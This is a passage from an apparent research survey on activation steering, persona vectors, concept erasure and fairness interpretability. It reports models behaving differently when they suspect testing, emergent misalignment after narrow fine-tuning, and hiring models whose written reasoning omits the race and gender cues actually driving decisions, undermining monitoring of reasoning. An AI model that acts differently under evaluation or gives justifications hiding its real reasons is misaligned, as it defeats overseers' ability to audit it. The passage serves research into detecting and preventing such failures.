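Four difference-in-means directions from the original model predicted the sign before it appeared about as well as chance, with median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four sets of prompts. One of them reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but the opening word of the prompt alone predicts the sign there with an AUROC of 0.973, so the score probably reflects a spurious feature of the dataset. Probes trained on text in which the model mentioned being tested did somewhat better, with a best median of 0.661.

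A possible excuse for the directions is that fine-tuning moved them. It can't have moved the most effective one entirely, since that direction still steers the fine-tuned model. Steering was weaker than simply telling the model what was going on, though:

| Dataset | Rate of § with no intervention | Steered toward "test" | Told it is a test | Steered toward "real use" | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
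| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 94.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Real users' messages | 14.8% | 37.5% | 62.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |

Where the cues were strongest (last row), steering left nine out of ten signs in place. This result matters most for anyone hoping to hide the test from the model.

Successful steering is also weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering at the usual fixed strength with a method that sets the strength according to the context. Random directions rarely steered a model successfully at a fixed strength, but they could when the strength depended on context, even though they were useless for monitoring the concept. Much of the control in context-dependent steering must therefore come from choosing when and how strongly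 to steer.

### Side effects

Steering moves the activations on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the trait. If the steering direction overlaps with one that the model uses for something else, steering affects that use too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts that the models had to work into their answers. It measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests, among other things.

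No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. Difference in means was among the weaker methods. On the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered relevance to the question by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. These experiments added concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about suppressing them. A prompt may also be less dependable when fine-tuning has already changed the model's character.

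*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, up from 0%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate and partly restored its alignment score. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), subtracting a vector reduced misalignment in a model that handles images and text, but less than another round of fine-tuning on harmless examples, which itself only lowered the misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8.

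Preventative steering seemed to avoid these drawbacks. In follow-up experiments in 2025, Chen and Arditi recommended it because it preserved the model's score on MMLU. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also preserved the model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, adding the matching persona vector during training at strengths from 0 to 3. They then removed the vector and measured how often harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded.

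| Model | Trait | Trait expression, strength 3 | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

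The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed the change in refusals.

In these runs the side effect was mostly beneficial, probably because training on invented facts had weakened the models' refusals and steering counteracted part of that weakening. Tang and colleagues measured attack success only in fine-tuned models, so it is unknown how much the training weakened refusals.

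The sycophancy results are less reassuring because safety improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change, a second benchmark of harmful requests improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe prompts on a third rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while the third benchmark improved. Each figure comes from a single run without a confidence interval, so some of the smaller changes, including Llama's rise on HarmBench, may be noise.

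The audit can't show whether steering works better during training or at run time, because Tang and colleagues applied run-time steering to the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. Trait expression was only 4–34% in the original models, compared with 89–100% after fine-tuning, so there was little to remove. Run-time steering reduced it to below 6%, usually without much loss of coherence. The exception was hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40% at the highest steering strength.

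### Projecting out a persona during training

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. As with the colored digits in the earlier robustness example, a model can fit the narrow data in more than one way, and the fit it learns generalizes badly.

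Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps a model from fitting its training data in an unwanted way. It projects chosen directions out of the activations at every training step, so the model has to fit the examples without using them. The directions come from comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one. According to Nadaf, the method reduced emergent misalignment by about a factor of ten, but the comparison requires training a misaligned model first.

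Nadaf's own study removes this requirement by taking the directions from the model before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write each response once, under neutral instructions. The model then read the response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations could reflect only the description of the speaker. The standard persona vector lacks this control because it averages over two sets of responses with different words.

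He took the four strongest directions from many such differences in each of four unrelated subject areas, including code and sports. The four sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The shared directions might still have captured a writing style, so he built a second set from contrasts in style. About 82% of the shared persona directions lay outside this second set.

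The next step was fine-tuning on bad advice. An answer counted as misaligned if a grader scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

- With no intervention, 27.7% of answers were misaligned.
- With the persona directions projected out of the activations throughout training, none were, on any of the 83 test questions.
- With the same number of random directions projected out, 27.5% were.

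The random control is weaker than it looks because this model's activations have 5,120 dimensions. A few random directions carry almost none of what the model uses, whereas the persona directions may carry a lot. Nadaf didn't run a control that matched the amount of activity removed. He did check whether the projection was damaging the direction that makes the model act as an assistant, which overlaps with the persona directions. The misalignment rate was still zero after he excluded that overlap.

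He also ran the reverse experiment, adding the persona directions to the original model without fine-tuning it. The misalignment rate rose with each increase in the amount added, up to 45.4%, while a random vector of equal size had no effect. This supports his explanation of why the effects of narrow training spread. He argues that the model already represents what kind of author is writing and uses that representation on every subject. Because competent bad advice is evidence of a bad author, training on it also changes the model's answers about other subjects.

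### Timing, and the lost skill

The projection worked only when it acted on activations during training. When Nadaf projected the same directions out of a finished misaligned model as it generated text, about 36% of the misalignment went away (confidence interval 17% to 52%). When he blocked the weights from updating along those directions, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block.

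He then tried three ways of repairing the weights after training. One tried to separate the general disposition from the ability to depict a bad character, but it reduced the ability more than the disposition. Another subtracted the persona component from the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, but this component was only 0.3% of the change and removing it didn't help.

The last repair projected the persona directions out of the weights that write to the residual stream. Nadaf tested it by adding the persona directions back into the activations at increasing doses. If the edit had removed the disposition, the model should have needed a larger dose to misbehave, but it needed the same dose as the unedited model. He also repeated the extraction on the edited model, and about 97% of the new persona directions lay inside the space he had cleared. Repeating the extraction resembles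 a leakage test in fairness research, which trains a fresh classifier on the erased representations to see what it recovers.

The evidence from the three repairs is limited. Nadaf converted the activation directions into weights in the same simple way for all three, and notes that a better conversion might work. He also had no graded answers for this part of the study, so he instead measured how much more probable the model made a misaligned answer than an aligned one.

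Successful prevention also stopped the fine-tuned model from following its narrow training, which it did in 90.2% of cases before the projection and in none afterward. This is partly a result of the scoring. The narrow task was to give bad advice, and Nadaf measured it with the same alignment grades, so anything that made every answer well aligned would bring the figure to zero. He also did not test the projected model's general ability.

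So it isn't clear whether the projection removed a tendency toward misalignment or stopped the model from representing a reckless character at all. For a model trained on bad medical advice, few people would care which. But a novelist's writing assistant needs to portray villains, and a developer whose useful training data contain hidden flaws would want to keep the useful part. A milder training constraint, which limited where the weights could change, also weakened the model's ability to play a capable villain on request.

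This is one author's study of one model, and parts of it did not reproduce the original phenomenon. When Nadaf fine-tuned on Betley and colleagues' code data, the insecure code produced misaligned answers in 1.8–5.2% of cases and the security-course version in 4.5–8.0%, the opposite of the expected order. The zero rate comes from a different recipe with a much stronger effect. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found that emergent misalignment often fails to appear in other open models.

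### The debt to fairness research

In the notes to his reference list, Nadaf describes the erasure method INLP as "the original project-out-a-concept-subspace method" and another, LEACE, as "the principled projection our ablation resembles". He therefore knew the fairness work and saw his own method as the same kind of operation, but he doesn't say there that he built his method from it. He credits the design of his causal experiments to a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on a single direction in its activations.

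Persona vectors are more distantly connected to fairness research. Zeng and colleagues trace them to contrastive activation addition, a steering method published by Rimsky and colleagues in 2024, and to other work on controlling language models from the inside. Yang and colleagues cite Bolukbasi's word-embedding paper for the idea that concepts correspond to directions, but only in passing and as one of several sources, so a common origin is at least as likely as direct borrowing.

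## Interpretability tools tested on occupation and hiring bias

Gender labels are easier to check than a grader's opinion of a model's character, so fairness tasks are a convenient test for interpretability research, the study of how models work internally. In the first of the two main experiments, Samuel Marks and his colleagues stopped a classifier from relying on gender without using any gender labels. In the second, Marks and Adam Karvonen edited race and gender out of the activations of models screening job applicants.

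### When gender fits the labels perfectly

Ravfogel, Belrose and their colleagues tested concept erasure on web biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues presented at a 2019 fairness conference.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the Bias in Bios dataset to build a training set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier can fit this data by recognizing profession, gender, or some mixture of the two. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so a classifier that learned only gender would get half of it wrong.

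Linear erasure can't fix this because LEACE needs gender labels, which are identical to the profession labels in this training set. Giving men and women the same average representation would also give professors and nurses the same average, so a linear classifier could no longer learn to tell the professions apart. Putting extra weight on neglected groups doesn't work either, because the training set contains no male nurses or female professors.

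Marks and colleagues chose this worst case partly because of a worry about training advanced AI with human feedback. When an overseer rewards answers to questions the overseer can check, a model that answers correctly earns the same rewards as a model that says whatever the overseer will approve. The two would differ only on questions too hard for the overseer to check, and nobody has reliable labels for those. In the biographies, profession stands for correctness and gender stands for approval.

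### Finding, judging and switching off features

The method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), replaces the missing labels with a person's judgment about what the classifier is using. The classifier was linear, and its input was the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, averaged over all the words of a biography.

To judge what a classifier uses, a person needs units that they can understand. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

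- x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + ...

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is its strength on the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both the error in reproducing x and the total strength, and the penalty on strength drives most strengths to zero on any given input. A direction with its strength is called a feature. For Pythia-70M, each dictionary held 32,768 features. The sums missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and the researchers kept the remainder as an error term so that rewriting an activation would not change the model's output.

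SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Find the features that affect the classifier's predictions. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss when its strength goes to zero. There are too many features to test one at a time, so the researchers estimate the effect from the slope of the loss. If a feature has strength 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 per unit of strength, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.6. The slope can change along the way, so they measure it at ten points. This step left 67 features.
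2. Have a person judge each one. The judge reads passages where the feature is strongest and looks at the words whose probability changes most without it. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers marked it as irrelevant to profession. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they marked 55 of the 67 as irrelevant.
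3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model reads a biography.
4. If accuracy has suffered, refit the linear classifier on the same training set.

None of these steps uses the test set or a gender label.

### Accuracy against the baselines

The researchers compared SHIFT with several alternatives. Concept bottleneck probing scores each biography by its similarity to 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies it using only those 20 scores. Two "skylines" have an unfair advantage because they use gender labels from balanced data to choose which 55 features or neurons to switch off. The last row shows a classifier trained on balanced data.

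| Method | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

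The middle column shows how often the classifier's answers match gender if "nurse" is read as "woman" and "professor" as "man". The ideal is 50%. The uncorrected classifier had learned gender almost exclusively. Since the four groups are the same size, the first row implies that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, and about 24% on female professors and male nurses.

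Choosing which features to remove by human judgment worked at least as well as choosing them with labels. Both methods gave 88.5% accuracy on profession, but human judgment gave much higher accuracy on the worst group.

Refitting could have undone the correction, because gender still predicted every label in the training set. It didn't, and the refitted classifier's predictions matched gender only 52% of the time. This is a weaker check than a leakage test, which would train a probe to predict gender from any gender information that remained. The refitted classifier could fit the labels without that information, because profession predicted them equally well.

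Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate survey, raters gave the features in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, and the neurons 36.0. The raters came from an online group for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and may be better than most people at interpreting features and neurons.

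Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are, but they built the biography dataset around gender, and the judge can easily spot pronouns and first names. A feature that tracks what an overseer will approve could be much harder to tell from one that tracks what is true.

SHIFT's test comes from fairness research, but the paper credits a study that switched off parts of an image model as the inspiration for the method. The paper lists INLP and LEACE among earlier ways to edit out unwanted concepts, and distinguishes SHIFT from them because they need data that separate the unwanted signal from the right answer.

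### Specialized features and larger models

An autoencoder trained on general text can miss concepts that are rare in that text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used five biographies as a search query to retrieve 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of similar text, then trained the existing autoencoders further on it. This raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before refitting, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% after refitting.

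The first gain is hard to interpret. Muhamed and colleagues ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data instead of having a person judge them, and this ranking requires the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. Their figures for the general autoencoders are also identical to the human-judged results in the table above, so the comparison may mix two ways of choosing features.

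The other test gives clearer evidence. Cutting the general autoencoders to an eighth of their size lowered worst-group accuracy to 48.6%, or 57.1% with refitting. After specialized training, the small autoencoders reached 78.8%, or 88.5% with refitting. So SHIFT fails when the dictionary lacks the features SHIFT needs, and training on a modest amount of relevant text can add them.

In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper way to find the features that a person should read. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a linear model that predicts the label y from the feature strengths z at one layer, with a penalty on the size of its weights a:

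- minimize over a: loss(y, a · z) + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the judge reads the features with the largest remaining weights. The calculation took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, and 107.4 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908.4 for SHIFT. These times exclude the judge's work, which probably takes longer than either calculation because both methods produce dozens of features to read.

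The comparison is also useful because it tests SHIFT on larger models. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, refitted | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, refitted | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |

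Without refitting the classifier, SHIFT did far worse than concept bottleneck probing on both Gemma models. Refitting brought it above 90%, so the edited activations must still have contained the information about profession, and the old classifier no longer fit them.

With refitting, SHIFT had no clear advantage on the largest model over concept bottleneck probing, which needs only a list of 20 words. The list works because people can easily name words associated with nursing and teaching. It's much less obvious which 20 words would distinguish a correct answer from one that merely pleases an overseer.

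### Hiring bias that returns in realistic prompts

SHIFT repairs a small classifier built on top of a language model, but employers are more likely to put a résumé into a prompt and ask the model itself for a decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well fair results in simple prompts hold up in realistic ones.

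One study took 111 real résumés for information-technology jobs, gave each one names and pronouns that signaled a Black or White man or woman, and asked a model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on equal treatment.

Earlier studies had found that anti-bias instructions were enough to prevent hiring bias. This held in simple prompts, where the average gap between Black and White interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to nearly 12. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to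 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

Every clear gap favored Black over White candidates or female over male candidates. The gender gaps were generally smaller, and Gao and colleagues found gender gaps in the same direction in most newer models. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before deciding removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only candidates in the top 10% brought it back.

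Part of the difference between simple and realistic prompts may come from how many candidates the models accepted. The open models accepted 86–95% of candidates in the simple prompts, which limits how large a gap can be. When the prompts included Meta's details, they accepted 40–83%, and the two models with the largest gaps, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B, accepted the smallest shares. A bias that changes only borderline decisions would have a larger effect when more candidates are borderline. Real employers reject most applicants, so the high acceptance rates are a further reason to distrust the simple test.

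### Reasoning that never mentions race or gender

Some safety researchers hope to catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The hiring test gave Karvonen and Marks a way to test this approach, because they knew from the interview rates that race and gender were affecting decisions. They searched the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender as a reason.

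The study also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length. In one setting, it chose Black and female candidates 10–11 percentage points more often. Changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her IT skills from government work would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so a reviewer would have to see both to notice the problem. An employer with one real application would have only one of the explanations.

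The paper suggests that written reasoning may be more revealing on tasks that a model can't do without it. A model can screen a résumé without step-by-step reasoning, so it can easily produce a plausible justification for whatever it has decided.

### Affine concept editing

Since instructions failed and the written reasoning revealed nothing, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. They used affine concept editing, which *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) had introduced to control when chat models refuse requests. Belrose was also the lead author of the LEACE paper.

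The hiring version works in four steps, which the researchers repeated at every layer for both race and gender:

1. Compute the group means. The researchers ran the model on AI-written descriptions of people in situations such as hiring and credit decisions. They averaged the activations for each group, which gives, for example, r₊ for White people and r₋ for Black people.
2. Find a scaled direction. They subtracted one mean from the other, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescaled the whole vector to length 1. Call this u.
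3. Find the neutral midpoint, b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u), which is halfway between the two groups along u.
4. Shift every activation to the midpoint. An activation v becomes v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

For example, the representations in the first section's résumé screener averaged (3, 5) for men and (3, 1) for women, so u is (0, 1) and the midpoint along u is 3. A résumé at (4, 6) moves to (4, 3), and both group averages move to (3, 3).

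Plain projection would also make the averages equal, but it would put both at (3, 0). That is lower than either group's average, so the later layers would receive a value that was rare in training. Marshall and colleagues explain that activations often lie far from zero, so zero is not a natural default for them. When they projected a direction to zero in a model called Hermes Eagle, the model produced strings of meaningless characters. Affine editing kept its output coherent.

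Karvonen and Marks had the same problem with the Gemma-3 models, which could no longer give valid answers after zeroing. Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B tolerated it. Gemma-3 may have failed because its activations are unusually large, which would make zero an especially strange value.

The two versions move activations to different reference points. Marshall and colleagues use the average activation on examples without the behavior. No race or gender is the absence of the others, so a midpoint makes more sense for hiring.

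The scaling in step 2 reduced the damage to Gemma-3's general knowledge, but it can leave a difference between the group averages after the edit. Suppose the averages initially differ by (4, 4), and the standard deviations are 8 and 1. Scaling gives (0.5, 4), so u points almost entirely along the second coordinate. After the edit, the averages still differ by about (3.4, −0.4), so by the LEACE theorem the edit doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. Karvonen and Marks wanted to neutralize the influence of race and gender on decisions without removing the concepts from the model, so they weren't aiming for that guarantee.

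### Interview rates after the edit

Averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, the gaps after editing were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The table gives average interview rates with Meta's details in the prompt, along with the change in MMLU score.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
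| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.71 |

The gaps under a single instruction were sometimes larger. When instructed to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points after the edit, compared with 3.6 before it. Each figure is based on only 111 résumés, so some of this is noise.

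An edit that equalizes interview rates can also change the overall rate. Mistral ended up interviewing both groups at about the rate it had given White candidates, while Gemma-3 12B interviewed both groups more often than it had interviewed either before. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but correction alone would put the common rate between the two old ones, so the edit must also have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's overall acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

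The last test dealt with proxies. A résumé without a name can still contain clues to a candidate's race, much as ZIP code revealed group membership in the loan example. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about the alumni network of either a historically Black school (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown University or Emory University). Both pairs of schools were in the same two cities and had broadly similar standing. Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B favored candidates from the historically Black schools by about 7.6 points.

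The edit reduced the gap to about 1 point in Mistral and 2 points in Gemma-3 12B, both now slightly in favor of the other colleges. It had this effect even though the researchers had computed the directions from descriptions that didn't involve colleges. A college name also conveys prestige and region, so the original gap may not have been entirely about race. But an edit along race and gender directions should not remove a preference based only on prestige, unless those directions also carry some information about prestige.

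## Demographic traces that survive adversarial training

The fairness methods described so far edit representations that a model has already learned. Adversarial removal acts earlier, while the model is still learning its task. It uses three networks. An encoder h turns an input x into a vector, a task classifier c predicts the task label y from that vector, and an adversary a predicts the protected attribute z from the same vector. Training gives them conflicting objectives:

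- the adversary minimizes L(a(h(x)), z)
- the encoder and the task classifier minimize L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z)

L is the usual classification loss, and λ is the weight on making the adversary fail.

A gradient-reversal layer lets developers train all three networks at once. Ordinary training computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradients pass backward from the output to the input. The gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves the vector unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradients by −λ on the way back. Training therefore still improves the adversary, but it moves the encoder's weights in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

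Suppose that raising one encoder weight by a unit would lower the task loss by 0.3 and the adversary's loss by 0.2. With λ = 1, the net benefit is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the weight still rises, but by less than it would without the adversary. With λ = 2, the net benefit is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the weight falls, which raises the task loss.

### A loan from robustness research

Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the gradient-reversal layer in 2015 for domain adaptation, which means training a model on one kind of data so that it works on another. The variable to hide in that setting is an example's source, such as whether a photograph came from a shop's catalog or a customer's phone. That same year, Edwards and Storkey used an adversary to censor sensitive attributes, and in 2018 Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell used one to reduce unwanted bias.

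This history comes from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), by Elazar and Goldberg, who took the gradient reversal layer directly from Ganin and Lempitsky. In this case, fairness research borrowed from robustness research. Elazar and Goldberg don't say whether Edwards and Storkey also drew on Ganin and Lempitsky. Edwards and Storkey and Ganin and Lempitsky may both have started from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method that trains two networks against each other. The technique now has other names too. *FedAU2* (2025), for example, uses gradient reversal to hide gender or age in a recommender system's user vectors and calls this attribute unlearning.

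### Tweets labeled for race, gender and age

Elazar and Goldberg wanted to test adversarial removal on decisions about credit, insurance or hiring, but found no public dataset with the text and labels they needed. They instead used tweets with the emojis and user mentions deleted. The two tasks were to predict whether the deleted emojis were positive or negative and whether the tweet had mentioned another user.

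The race labels came from an earlier study that used location and wording to predict each user's race in a corpus of 59.2 million tweets. Elazar and Goldberg kept only predictions with more than 80% confidence. The labels therefore mark dialect (African-American English or Standard American English) and make race unusually easy to predict from text. The gender and age labels came from annotators who had looked up 436 users on LinkedIn, with age split into 18–34 and 35 or over. Each training set had about 160,000 tweets, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

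The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running vector. After training it, the researchers froze it and trained a new classifier to predict the protected attribute from its vectors. They say an attribute has leaked if this classifier predicts it better than chance.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
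|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Without adversarial training, the encoders learned all three attributes, although none helped with the tasks. Adversarial training reduced this leakage by more than half for race in the sentiment task, but hardly at all for gender.

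The adversary's accuracy did not reveal the remaining demographic traces. In the sentiment task, it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while a fresh classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The figure was 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

These leaks are small for a single tweet, but an attacker can combine many tweets by the same person. If a classifier is right 58.5% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets would be right about 95% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this figure is optimistic for the attacker.

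### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap by enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. This reduced leakage to 55.4% for gender, but no larger adversary improved on the original for race. They also tried raising λ, which reduced leakage in some settings, but with λ = 5 the sentiment classifier learned nothing and stayed at 50% accuracy.

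The third change was to train several adversaries at once, in the hope that each would find a different trace. With five adversaries, the leak fell to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. Two adversaries were worse than one for race, and with ten the model could not learn the main task.

They repeated the sentiment experiment on less balanced data, where race and sentiment were correlated. Without an adversary, the fresh classifier recovered race 73.5% of the time. One adversary lowered this to 60.6%, and five lowered it to 58.6% but also cut sentiment accuracy from 79.5% to 71.5%. Every larger adversary did worse than the standard one.

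To find where the leak came from, they split the encoder into its word vectors and its recurrent network, then swapped these parts between a leaky encoder, trained without an adversary, and a guarded one, trained with five adversaries.

| | Leaky word vectors | Guarded word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky recurrent network | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Guarded recurrent network | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Changing the recurrent network makes more difference than changing the word vectors, so most of the leak comes from how the encoder combines words. The hybrid that scored 67.8% leaked more than the fully leaky encoder, which suggests that the hybrids are only a rough guide. Some of the leak also came from individual words. Tweets for which the fresh classifiers consistently predicted the author's race correctly contained rarer words, such as "Bestfrand", and training updates the vectors for rare words only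 a few times.

### Why a beaten adversary proves little

An adversary that performs at chance shows only that one classifier, with its current weights, can't predict the demographic attribute from the encoder's representations. The encoder is trained at the same time, so the adversary is always learning from representations that are about to change.

In an extreme case, the encoder could write race as +1 or −1 in one coordinate and reverse the signs whenever the adversary learned to read them. The adversary would be right about half the time over the whole run, yet race would be perfectly readable throughout. A fresh classifier trained on the frozen encoder would find it easily. Even an adversary that is always wrong shows that race is still encoded, because reversing its answers makes them all correct. The tweet experiments don't show that this exact cycle took place, but it explains how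 two classifiers with the same architecture can get such different results.

Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on the encoder's representations of 90% of the training tweets, and these classifiers predicted the demographic attributes of the other 10% with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%. This ruled out the possibility that the encoder had removed demographic information from the training tweets and only failed to do so for new ones.

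Others have found the same gap outside text. In *PASS* (2025), a study of methods that hide private attributes in data, every adversarially trained method did well against its own adversary and significantly worse against a new one. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that even logistic regression recovered attributes after adversarial training, though less accurately than before. Researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from language models also need to test their methods against new adversaries.

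If a newly trained classifier can recover the demographic attribute, that proves a leak, but a failure doesn't rule one out, because the classifier may have been too weak or had too little data.

### Nonlinear traces and nonlinear erasers

LEACE avoids the moving target because it computes its edit from a formula, but its guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well classifiers could still detect an attribute after LEACE had erased it. They used photographs of faces encoded by four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, erasing one attribute in each pair and treating the other as the task. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers reached 0.538–0.554, and a small neural network reached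 0.863–0.903.

One response is to pass the representations through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that adds the squares of their entries as extra features, and do linear erasure on the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this blocks only classifiers that are linear in the new features, so a nonlinear classifier can still recover the attribute.

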